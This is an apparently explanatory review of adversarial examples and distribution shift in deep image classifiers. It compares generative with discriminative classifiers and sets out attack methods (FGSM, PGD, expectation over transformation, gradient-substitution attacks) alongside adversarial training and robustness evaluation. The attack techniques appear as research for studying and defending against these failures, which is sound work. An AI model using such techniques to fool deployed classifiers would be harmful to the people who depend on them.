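# Adversarial examples and poor out-of-distribution generalisation in deep classifiers, and whether generative models avoid them

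## Classifiers that predict labels and classifiers that model inputs

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as a photograph to "cat" or "dog". Since about 2012 the dominant classifiers have been deep neural networks trained on large collections of labelled examples. These networks are accurate on new examples of the same sort, but they fail in two well-documented ways. Deliberately altering an input slightly can make a network misclassify it even though a person sees no relevant change; researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Accuracy also drops, with no attacker involved, when the inputs come from a different hospital, camera or population than the training examples did. One proposed remedy is for the network to model what inputs of each class look like and choose a label by comparing the classes, instead of mapping inputs straight to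 labels. Researchers have disagreed about this remedy since at least 2014.

### How a deep classifier works

The input is a list of numbers, x. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels, so x has 784 entries. For a colour image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, x has 3,072 entries. The network passes x through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of adjustable numbers (the weights) and adds an offset. In the most common design, it then replaces every negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. The last layer omits the ReLU and produces one score (a logit) per class, f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on.

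The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y = k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)) / Σᵣ exp(fᵣ(x))

Every exponential is positive, and the division makes the results sum to one. Only the differences between scores affect the results, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Training needs a measure of how wrong these probabilities are. The usual one is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is −log p(y|x), with y the correct label. A network that puts probability 0.9 on the correct label incurs a loss of about 0.1, and one that puts 0.01 on it incurs about 4.6. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would change with each weight, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over, on small batches of examples. (The same calculation can run with respect to the pixels, which is what most attackers exploit.)

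The standard theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution of inputs and labels, and it defines a classifier's error as the probability of a mistake on a new draw from that distribution. Inputs from the training distribution are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from any other distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). A low test error is evidence that the classifier performs well on ID inputs, but the theory gives no guarantee for OOD inputs.

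### Two routes to the same label

A network of this kind is a discriminative classifier: it models p(y|x), the probability of the label given the input, and contains no model of the inputs themselves. A generative classifier starts from the other end. It models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, together with p(y), the share of each class, and obtains the label through Bayes' rule:

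p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x), where p(x) = Σ p(x|y) p(y), summed over the classes

Since p(x) is the same for every class, the classifier predicts the y that maximises p(x|y)p(y), where p(x|y) is the likelihood of the input under class y.

Suppose a machine sorts equal numbers of mandarins and oranges by diameter. Mandarins average 6 cm and oranges 8 cm, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm. To build a generative classifier, an engineer measures some fruit of each kind, computes the averages and the spread, and puts the two bell curves into Bayes' rule. The squared terms cancel, and the logarithm of the odds in favour of "orange" (the log-odds) is 2x − 14, where x is the diameter in centimetres. To build a discriminative classifier, the engineer assumes that the log-odds are a straight line in x and uses gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss to find its slope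 and offset. This is logistic regression, in effect a network with a single layer. Given enough fruit, it arrives at the same 2x − 14 without computing an average diameter.

| Diameter | Likelihood under "mandarin" | Likelihood under "orange" | Probability of "orange" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 cm | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 8 cm | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 22 cm | about 10⁻⁵⁶ | about 10⁻⁴³ | 1 − 10⁻¹³ |

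The last row is a watermelon. Both classifiers label it an orange with near-certainty, because the probability of the label depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, and a 22 cm mandarin is even less plausible than a 22 cm orange. So a generative classifier is not automatically more cautious than a discriminative one. But it also provides the likelihoods themselves, which are tiny under both classes, so anyone who checks p(x) before accepting the label can see that the object is not a fruit the classifier was built for. The discriminative classifier doesn't allow this check, because its parameters, 2 and −14, contain no information about which diameters are common.

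Deep networks behave much like the straight line. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that as almost any input is scaled up without limit, the softmax probability of some class tends to 1. This happens because a ReLU network consists of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out along any ray, the input stays within one piece, where each score grows in proportion to distance, so the gap between the top score and the others grows too. The theorem needs only the mild condition that no two classes have identical slopes in the same piece. It does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledged, because pixel values are bounded. But it is easy to make a network confident about inputs unlike its training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing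 Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network trained on MNIST digits. It gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8% on those mistakes.

A generative classifier can check for such inputs directly. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) pointed out that its logits represent log p(x, y), whereas it is unclear whether a discriminative network's logits have a comparable meaning. They proposed rejecting any input whose −log p(x) exceeds a threshold set from the mean and spread of −log p(x) on the training data. In the fruit example, this quantity averages about 1.8 for ordinary fruit and is about 100 for the watermelon. But the check can be no more reliable than its density model, and by 2018 Hein and colleagues had cited reports of generative models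 that gave high density to inputs from outside the class they were supposed to model.

### Why deep learning went discriminative

Although both routes lead to 2x − 14, the choice between them matters when data are scarce or when the assumed shape of p(x|y) is wrong. The standard analysis is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), which compares logistic regression with naive Bayes, a generative classifier that treats the features as independent within each class.

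Ng and Jordan showed that, with unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because both draw linear boundaries in their setting and logistic regression converges on the best one. But naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with far fewer examples. With n features, logistic regression needs a number of examples of order n, while naive Bayes needs only order log n. With yes-or-no features, naive Bayes estimates 2n frequencies by counting, and the chance that any one of them is badly off shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, so order log n examples are enough to make them all accurate. To ensure that small errors in the frequencies rarely change the decision, Ng and Jordan needed a further condition, roughly that a fixed fraction of the features carry information about the label. The generative classifier, naive Bayes, therefore does better on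 small training sets, and the discriminative one, logistic regression, does better on large sets.

Their experiments on 15 small datasets broadly fitted this picture, though less cleanly than later citations suggest. Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on “On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers”*, counted six of the 15 in which logistic regression never showed its expected advantage, mostly because the training sets were too small. They also objected to comparing logistic regression with naive Bayes, which makes an independence assumption that logistic regression does not need. Naive Bayes's higher final error may therefore result from a false assumption and have little to do with being generative. On the eight datasets with continuous measurements, they replaced naive Bayes with a generative model that allows correlated features. This model beat logistic regression on small samples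 and roughly matched it on large ones. They concluded that the choice between the two approaches depends on whether one has more confidence in one's model of p(y|x) or of p(x, y).

The pattern holds in modern settings, with exceptions. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, extended the theory to many classes and to the loss that practitioners minimise. They also trained both classifiers on features extracted by large vision networks, and naive Bayes approached its final accuracy faster in every case. Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, from scratch on nine text datasets. At 12 layers the generative versions led when labels were few, and the lead shrank as data grew. At one layer the generative versions had no such lead, because all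 the models performed near chance on small samples and only the discriminative one improved with more data.

For photographs, the discriminative approach was for a long time the obvious answer to Xue and Titterington's question. Nobody had a credible model of p(x|y) for thousands of correlated pixels, and treating the pixels as independent is plainly wrong. Labelled photographs had also become plentiful, which favours the discriminative approach. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, learned from more than a million of them. Ng and Jordan quote the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's earlier advice to "never solve a more general problem as an intermediate step". A discriminative network also needs only one pass per input, while a generative classifier normally needs at least one for each candidate label.

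However, every error rate in this comparison is for new samples from the training distribution, so the case for discriminative classifiers applies only to such samples. Adversarial examples and poor out-of-distribution generalisation, the two failures that revived interest in generative classifiers, both involve inputs from outside that distribution.

### Two failures

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error. They then shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale where 0 is blank and 1 is full ink, choosing up or down for each pixel according to the sign of its weight. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's error rose to 99%. Large networks were vulnerable to much smaller changes. A change of 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, changed the label that GoogLeNet, a leading photograph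 classifier of the time, gave to a picture.

The second failure happens without an attacker. Camelyon17 is a set of microscope images of tissue, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) reports that networks trained in the standard way scored 95.2% on new images from the three training hospitals and 78.3% on images from the fourth. A likely reason is that hospitals stain and prepare their slides differently, and the networks relied on traces of the preparation that happened to correlate with the diagnosis. Researchers call this a shortcut.

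Adversarial examples and distribution shift differ in how the bad input arises. An attacker searches the small changes available to a single image for one that causes an error, so the worst case matters, and a network can do well against random changes of the same size and still fail against the worst one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random shifts added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, hardly better than the 89.4% of an ordinary network. At the fourth hospital there is no attacker, the change can be large and visible, and average accuracy over the incoming images matters. Progress on one problem need not carry over to the other, and Li, Kumar and Pathak cite earlier studies which found that adversarial robustness did not translate into robustness to distribution shift.

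Generative classifiers are hoped to help with both adversarial examples and poor out-of-distribution generalisation. A discriminative network can reach a low loss using whatever few features separate the classes in training, and learning other features then reduces the loss very little. A model of p(x|y) has to account for the whole input, including the shape of the cells as well as the tint of the stain, so it cannot rely on the shortcut alone. And if adversarial examples lie away from the region where real data of the predicted class are found, as many researchers conjectured, a good model should give them low likelihood. The worry is that modelling inputs is a much harder task than predicting labels, and perhaps the wrong one. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma reported that two of their fully generative classifiers scored below 50% on unattacked CIFAR-10 pictures, and that a much deeper generative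 model, a conditional PixelCNN++, reached only 72.4%. A label with ten possible classes carries at most 3.3 bits of information, while describing all the pixels takes thousands, so a model can become much better at describing pictures with hardly any improvement in labelling them.

There was also early evidence that modelling the input does not by itself make a classifier robust. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine, a generative network that classified clean MNIST digits with 0.88% error without a separate discriminative model on top. Under the same 0.25 limit per pixel, its error rose to 97.5%. They left open the possibility that another form of generative training would do better.

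## How adversarial perturbations are found and how robustness is measured

The Boltzmann machine's 97.5% error was measured with one attack and one limit on how much each pixel could change. A better attack could only have raised the error, and a tighter limit would have lowered it. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless its author specifies which changes the attacker may make and how thoroughly the attack searched them.

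### The first adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example" and found such examples by solving an optimisation problem. They took an image x and a wrong label l of their choosing, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier f output l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

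Here ‖r‖₂ is the Euclidean length of r. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l) instead. The second term is small when the network assigns a high probability to label l, and they adjusted c until the network classified x + r as l.

The search succeeded on every image tested in every network studied. AlexNet labelled a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich" after changes too small to see, averaging 0.0065 per pixel (root mean square) on a scale with a full range of 1. On MNIST, a network still classified 51% of digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

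The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were built for, a property now known as transfer. Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network on the first half. They then perturbed test digits until this network misclassified all of them, and showed the same digits to two other networks. A network with different layer sizes but the same training images misclassified 26.2% of the digits, and one with the same layer sizes but trained on the second half misclassified 5.9%. Random noise of the same size gave error rates of 2.6% and 2.4%. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations from 0.06 to 0.1, the networks' error rates rose to 98% and 43%, while their error rates on random noise stayed below 3%.

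Because adversarial examples can transfer between networks, an attacker with no access to a network can train a substitute, attack it, and try the results on the real target. How well this works varies. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports that minimal perturbations transferred much less between ImageNet networks than earlier work on MNIST had suggested. The two findings are compatible, since a minimal perturbation only just crosses the decision boundary of the network it was built for, and enlarged perturbations transferred far better in the MNIST experiments.

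### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation δ is a list of numbers δᵢ, one for each entry of the input, and a norm condenses the list into a single size. Research on adversarial examples mostly uses these:

- L0 is the number of entries that change at all. (Strictly speaking it isn't a norm, but the name has stuck.)
- L2 is the Euclidean length, √(Σ δᵢ²).
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

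An image file usually stores each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The standard limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ norm of 8/255, which lets the attacker change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight levels, or about 3% of the range. Another common limit is an L2 norm of 0.5. If the change is spread evenly, each value can move by only about 2.3 levels, but the attacker may instead change a single value by half the range.

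| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 8 levels | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.03 |
| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

These two changes have almost the same L2 norm, but the first looks like a faint film over the picture and the second is a white dot. An L∞ limit of 8/255 allows only the first. Norms of this kind also don't measure how noticeable a change is. Moving a detailed picture one pixel to the left, for example, is barely visible, but it changes most of the pixel values, some of them a lot.

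A threat model specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation, the limit on its size (usually written ε) and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's weights and any defence used with it. In the black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs.

### From one step to many

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used is slow. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single calculation. Let L(x) be the network's loss on the correct label and gᵢ the rate at which the loss changes with pixel i, which backpropagation supplies. For a small perturbation,

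L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σ gᵢδᵢ

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible while no δᵢ exceeds ε in size. Each term depends on its own δᵢ only, so the attacker can maximise the terms one by one: δᵢ should be +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

where ∇L(x) is the list of all the gᵢ. The loss rises by roughly ε Σ|gᵢ|, a sum over every pixel, which is why many tiny changes can have a large joint effect. For logistic regression the method finds the exact worst case, and the attack on handwritten 3s and 7s described earlier was an instance of it. Under an L2 limit, the same reasoning leads to a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

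In a deep network the straight-line approximation holds only close to x, and a full step of size ε can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The projection Π moves a point that has left the permitted region back to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ limit, it clips each value separately. If a colour value starts at 100, with ε = 8 levels and α = 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. If changes to other pixels reverse the sign of the gradient for this value during the run, later steps lower it, whereas a single-step attack cannot change direction. Attackers usually repeat the run from several random points in the permitted region and keep the most damaging result.

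PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested it by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at different perturbations, but their final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Taking more steps did strengthen the attack. One of their CIFAR-10 networks kept 56.1% accuracy under FGSM, which takes a single step, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

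The loss during an attack is a poor substitute for counting the network's errors. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded complete PGD runs against small networks trained on pictures of clothing. The average loss curves looked similar for networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to put adversarial examples into the training set. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on clean and FGSM digits equally, and regenerated the FGSM digits throughout training. The network's error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, although its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%. But Mądry and colleagues found that FGSM training at larger values of ε gave no robustness against PGD. A single-step attack such as FGSM produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to resist only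 those.

They instead wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all permitted δ ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the average runs over the training examples. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and they approximated it with seven steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the resulting images. Danskin's theorem justifies alternating between the two, because it implies that the gradient of the loss at the worst perturbation gives a direction in which the worst-case loss falls. ReLU networks do not satisfy the theorem's smoothness condition, and PGD only approximates the maximum, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

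If the inner maximum were exact and the resulting loss close to zero, no permitted perturbation could cause an error. In practice the loss stays well above zero, and running seven attack steps for every training step takes roughly eight times the computation. The network must also be large, because small networks that could learn to classify unperturbed images ended up predicting the same class for every image when trained against PGD.

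Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide network that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 scored 95.2% after standard training and 87.3% after adversarial training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this drop for 186 adversarially trained models. Where the same architecture had a published score from ordinary training, the robust version scored lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with a hundred classes), both at 8/255 in L∞, and by 8.5 on ImageNet at 4/255. Many of the robust models also had extra or synthetic training images, so the comparison may understate the drop caused by adversarial training.

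The min-max problem covers only the perturbations that the designer permits. Training against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 covers the faint film in the table above but not the white dot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites earlier evidence that training on L∞ examples alone gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. Consistent with this, *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points for ten CIFAR-10 models from a leaderboard for L∞ robustness. Mądry and colleagues had been more hopeful about MNIST, where their L∞-trained network kept good accuracy under quite large L2 perturbations. But they used PGD, a gradient attack, to find those perturbations, and the failure of such an attack is weak evidence of robustness.

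### Why measured robustness is only an upper bound

Strictly defined, robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted perturbation. Nobody can check them all. With 17 possible shifts for each colour value (from −8 to +8 levels), a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17³⁰⁷² perturbed versions. Researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, point out, this count gives an upper bound, because a stronger attack may break some of the survivors. (Certified defences work from the other side and prove a lower bound.)

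The bound can be very loose. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to one of ten levels before the network classifies the image. A very small change to a pixel then usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples remain, because a slightly larger change pushes pixels across a rounding threshold. Disabling the search without removing the errors is called gradient masking.

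Athalye and colleagues tested how common masked gradients were among defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. They examined the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks circumvented six of these completely and one partially, under the threat models that the defences' designers had chosen. The remaining two used forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not show that they were less robust than claimed.

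Thermometer encoding, one of the broken defences, was similar to the rounding example because it replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 0.031 (about 8/255). Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. The resulting gradient was slightly wrong but still useful, and accuracy fell to 0%. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy fell from a claimed 80% to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47% in the same study, so adding the encoding reduced robustness.

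Other defences relied on chance. One of them resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a bad guide to the next. The remedy, expectation over transformation, is to attack the average. If t is a random transformation, the gradient of the average output equals the average of the gradients:

∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

An attacker can estimate the right-hand side by drawing several transformations at each step and averaging. The designers of the resizing defence had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and said that attacking the full range of random choices was computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used this averaging to reduce the accuracy to 0.0%. Ten samples per step were enough against a defence that switched off neurons at random.

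A defence's own results often show signs of gradient masking. Without masking, an attack of many steps should beat one of a single step, and an attacker who knows the weights should beat one who doesn't. Random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses. A larger ε should make the attack more successful, and with no limit on ε the success rate should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace the whole image. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed one of these signs, because examples transferred from another network reduced its accuracy to 67%, while its designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. Software can automate some of these checks, and a test in *Auto-ART* detected 11 of 12 configurations known to mask gradients. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list of signs may not cover every case.

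They therefore asked for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after the defence is final, with full knowledge of how it works and no restriction except the threat model. If the defence then changes, the evaluation has to start again. In their view, making an attack take ten seconds instead of one also offers no protection.

### Standard attacks and the current record

Adaptive attacks take skill and time, and results from different attackers are hard to compare. Croce and Hein's *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, which gives every defence the same minimum test of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and use different loss functions. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random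 changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, so the share of robust images can be much lower than under any single attack if the attacks succeed on different images.

Better attacks lower measured robust accuracy even on well-behaved models. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks. In a worked example for its software, a model has 58% robust accuracy under a basic PGD attack on a small sample of CIFAR-10 images, and 54% under the first of AutoAttack's components. The full ensemble is still the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as the benchmark that researchers widely consider the most reliable.

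A fixed set of attacks can still overestimate the robustness of an unusual defence. *RobustBench*, the paper on the leaderboard, therefore invites outside evaluations with adaptive attacks, and some of these have lowered scores considerably. A 2021 model that added a differential-equation component to an existing robust network scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. Adversarial examples computed on the original network and transferred to the new one reduced this to 64.20%. More recently, a method called MeanSparse scored 75.28%, which Bunzel gives as the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. An attack that used the same gradient substitution as the attack on thermometer encoding lowered this to 73.10%, so the model now ranks second on RobustBench.

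The table's figures for the two CIFAR datasets come from the leaderboard as of spring 2026, at 8/255 in L∞. The ImageNet row is Bunzel's average over 30 robust models at 4/255, so the best ImageNet models do better than that.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.14% | 44.04% |
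| CIFAR-10 | Best entry (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | Best entry (2023) | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Average of 30 robust models | 73.12% | 46.69% |

On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2017, and clean accuracy has recovered most of what it first lost to adversarial training. The method is still adversarial training, but with much larger networks and, for the best entry, 300 million synthetic images. Mixing a robust network with an ordinary one can also give high clean accuracy, and one such combination reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. Even so, changes that people would hardly notice make the best model misclassify about a fifth of the images it otherwise gets right, although the task is only to sort small pictures into ten classes. With a hundred classes, the best model misclassifies more than two fifths of such images.

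All these models choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, learned to match images with captions from a far larger and more varied collection. Salvatore and colleagues cite a demonstration from the same year that CLIP is also vulnerable to adversarial examples. In their own experiments, they adjusted random noise until CLIP's similarity score for a caption such as "a photo of a cat" reached 0.6. Real photographs typically score about 0.3 against a caption that vague. The experiment shows that following the gradient leads to confident mistakes in a model trained on captions as well. It doesn't measure robust accuracy, because the adjusted noise isn't a small change to a photograph. These results don't establish how easily small perturbations mislead the vision-language models now in wide use, which are much larger and newer than CLIP.

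## Geometric explanations of adversarial examples

Gradient attacks find errors very close to almost every image that an undefended network classifies correctly, but their success does not explain why the errors are so close. Many proposed explanations start from the number of dimensions in the input. Each colour value in an image is one coordinate, so a CIFAR-10 image is a point in a 3,072-dimensional cube, and a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph is a point in a 150,528-dimensional cube. Intuitions about distance and volume from two or three dimensions often fail in such spaces.

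### Linearity

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the large number of small contributions to a score. For a linear score Σ wᵢxᵢ, shifting each entry by ε with the fast gradient sign method raises the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With n weights of size m, the rise is εmn. If the signs of the shifts are random instead, most of the contributions cancel and the typical change is only εm√n. The attack therefore changes the score √n times as much as random noise typically does, or about 388 times as much for the larger photograph. This would explain why an invisible change can be so effective when random noise of the same size has almost no effect.

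Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are "too linear" to resist such a perturbation. ReLU units are designed to behave linearly over most of their range because that makes training easier. Engineers also tune older sigmoid networks, whose units level off for large inputs, to keep those units mostly in their nearly linear range. Goodfellow and colleagues' main evidence was that the fast gradient sign method, which is exact only for a linear score, works well on deep networks.

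Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved something similar for convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Their network has two classes, and the sign of its single output decides between them. In outline, the proof combines three facts that hold with high probability when the weights are random:

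- The output for the given image is at most some constant a in size.
- The gradient at the image has a length of at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so the network is roughly linear over that whole region.

Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the output by at least 2C/3 × 2a/C = 4a/3, which is more than enough to reverse its sign. They also showed that a single gradient step is enough, with probability at least 0.95. The length of the step does not depend on the size of the image, but the length of the image, as a vector, grows with the square root of the number of entries, so the relative change shrinks as images get larger. An earlier proof, in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025), established that such perturbations exist at a greater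 distance, but did not give a way to find them.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers that do not widen much from one to the next, and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The proof's lower bound on the gradient also shrinks with each added layer, so for a deep network the step guaranteed to change the label may be longer than the image vector unless the image is enormous. The most important assumption is that the weights are random, as in an untrained network, whose labels mean nothing. The theorem therefore shows that networks are sensitive to small changes before training, but does not establish how much of this sensitivity remains afterwards.

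Measurements on trained networks are less favourable to the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of a ReLU network, and that the path between them crosses more pieces than a path in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. This conclusion seems too strong, since a score can rise almost steadily along a path that crosses many pieces. The success of many-step attacks is stronger evidence against the linear explanation. Recomputing the gradient would gain nothing if the gradient stayed the same, so Salvatore and colleagues take PGD's advantage over single-step attacks as a sign that non-linearity matters.

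Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, mapped the boundaries around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. For each image they found the nearest boundary point, then the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes to the image became noticeable only beyond about the fiftieth direction. This contradicts an early conjecture by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated points, and supports Goodfellow and colleagues, who expected them to fill broad regions. But in an exactly linear classifier with ten classes, ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search would run out of directions after nine. Adversarial training also made the boundaries flatter as well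 as more distant, the opposite of what one would expect if excessive linearity made networks fragile.

### Boundary tilting

The original argument also has a gap. The attacker's effect on the score grows in proportion to n, but so does the score of an ordinary image if every added pixel carries some evidence about the class. In that case, adding pixels gives the attacker no relative advantage. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, called the formal argument unconvincing and described classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples. They also noted that the perturbations that fool logistic regression on 3s and 7s look very different from those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs.

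One geometric explanation concerns the angle between the decision boundary and the data. Suppose that inputs have two coordinates, and that every example of one class lies at (−1, 0) and every example of the other at (1, 0). A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + kx₂ is correct on every example for any value of k. The distance from (1, 0) to its boundary is 1/√(1 + k²). With k = 0, the boundary is vertical and the distance is 1. With k = 20, the boundary is nearly parallel to the line through the two classes, and a change of 0.05, mostly in the second coordinate, is enough to cross it. Both classifiers have the same test accuracy because the second coordinate does not vary in the test data.

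Real images vary little in many directions, so a decision boundary has plenty of room to tilt. Tanay and Griffin linked the tilt of linear classifiers to weak regularisation, that is, too small a penalty on large weights during training. With a very strong penalty, the classifier approaches one that picks the class with the nearest average image, and adversarial examples are as weak as they can be. With a very small penalty, the classifier tilts to overfit the training data. This account explains how a linear classifier can be either robust or fragile in the same number of dimensions. It is less clear that overfitting is why deep networks tilt, since they may also use low-variance directions because these help to predict the labels of new images, as the theory of non-robust features holds.

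### Concentration of measure

Other researchers have tried to show that adversarial examples are unavoidable for any classifier, however it was trained. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies close to any set that isn't extremely small.

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied an artificial problem in which one class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. They proved that, for a given error rate on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is greatest when the mistakes form a cap, like the ice around a pole. This maximum depends only on the error rate and the dimension.

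In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere is far from most points. In n dimensions, the height of a random point above the equator is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so when n is large, nearly all of the sphere's area lies close to the equator. A cap covering 1% must start at a height of about 2.33/√n, which is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. If the classifier's mistakes fill this cap, an average point is about that far from a mistake, although the other class is 0.3 away. Any other arrangement of mistakes covering the same area would bring them closer on average.

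However, the theorem applies only to classifiers that make mistakes. A program that computes an input's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15 makes none, and no perturbation smaller than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns a nearly perfect and robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. It also notes that standard networks are extremely difficult to train to be robust on this problem when the dimension is large. So the spheres show how a small error rate leads to nearby errors, but the geometry does not force a classifier to make errors.

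*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) applies similar reasoning to images with random noise. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. If each entry receives independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the noise's component towards the boundary also has standard deviation σ, in any number of dimensions. The error rate in noise is therefore Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An error rate of 1% corresponds to d = 2.33σ, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. In 150,528 dimensions the noise has a typical length of 0.1 × √150,528, or about 39, but nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary.

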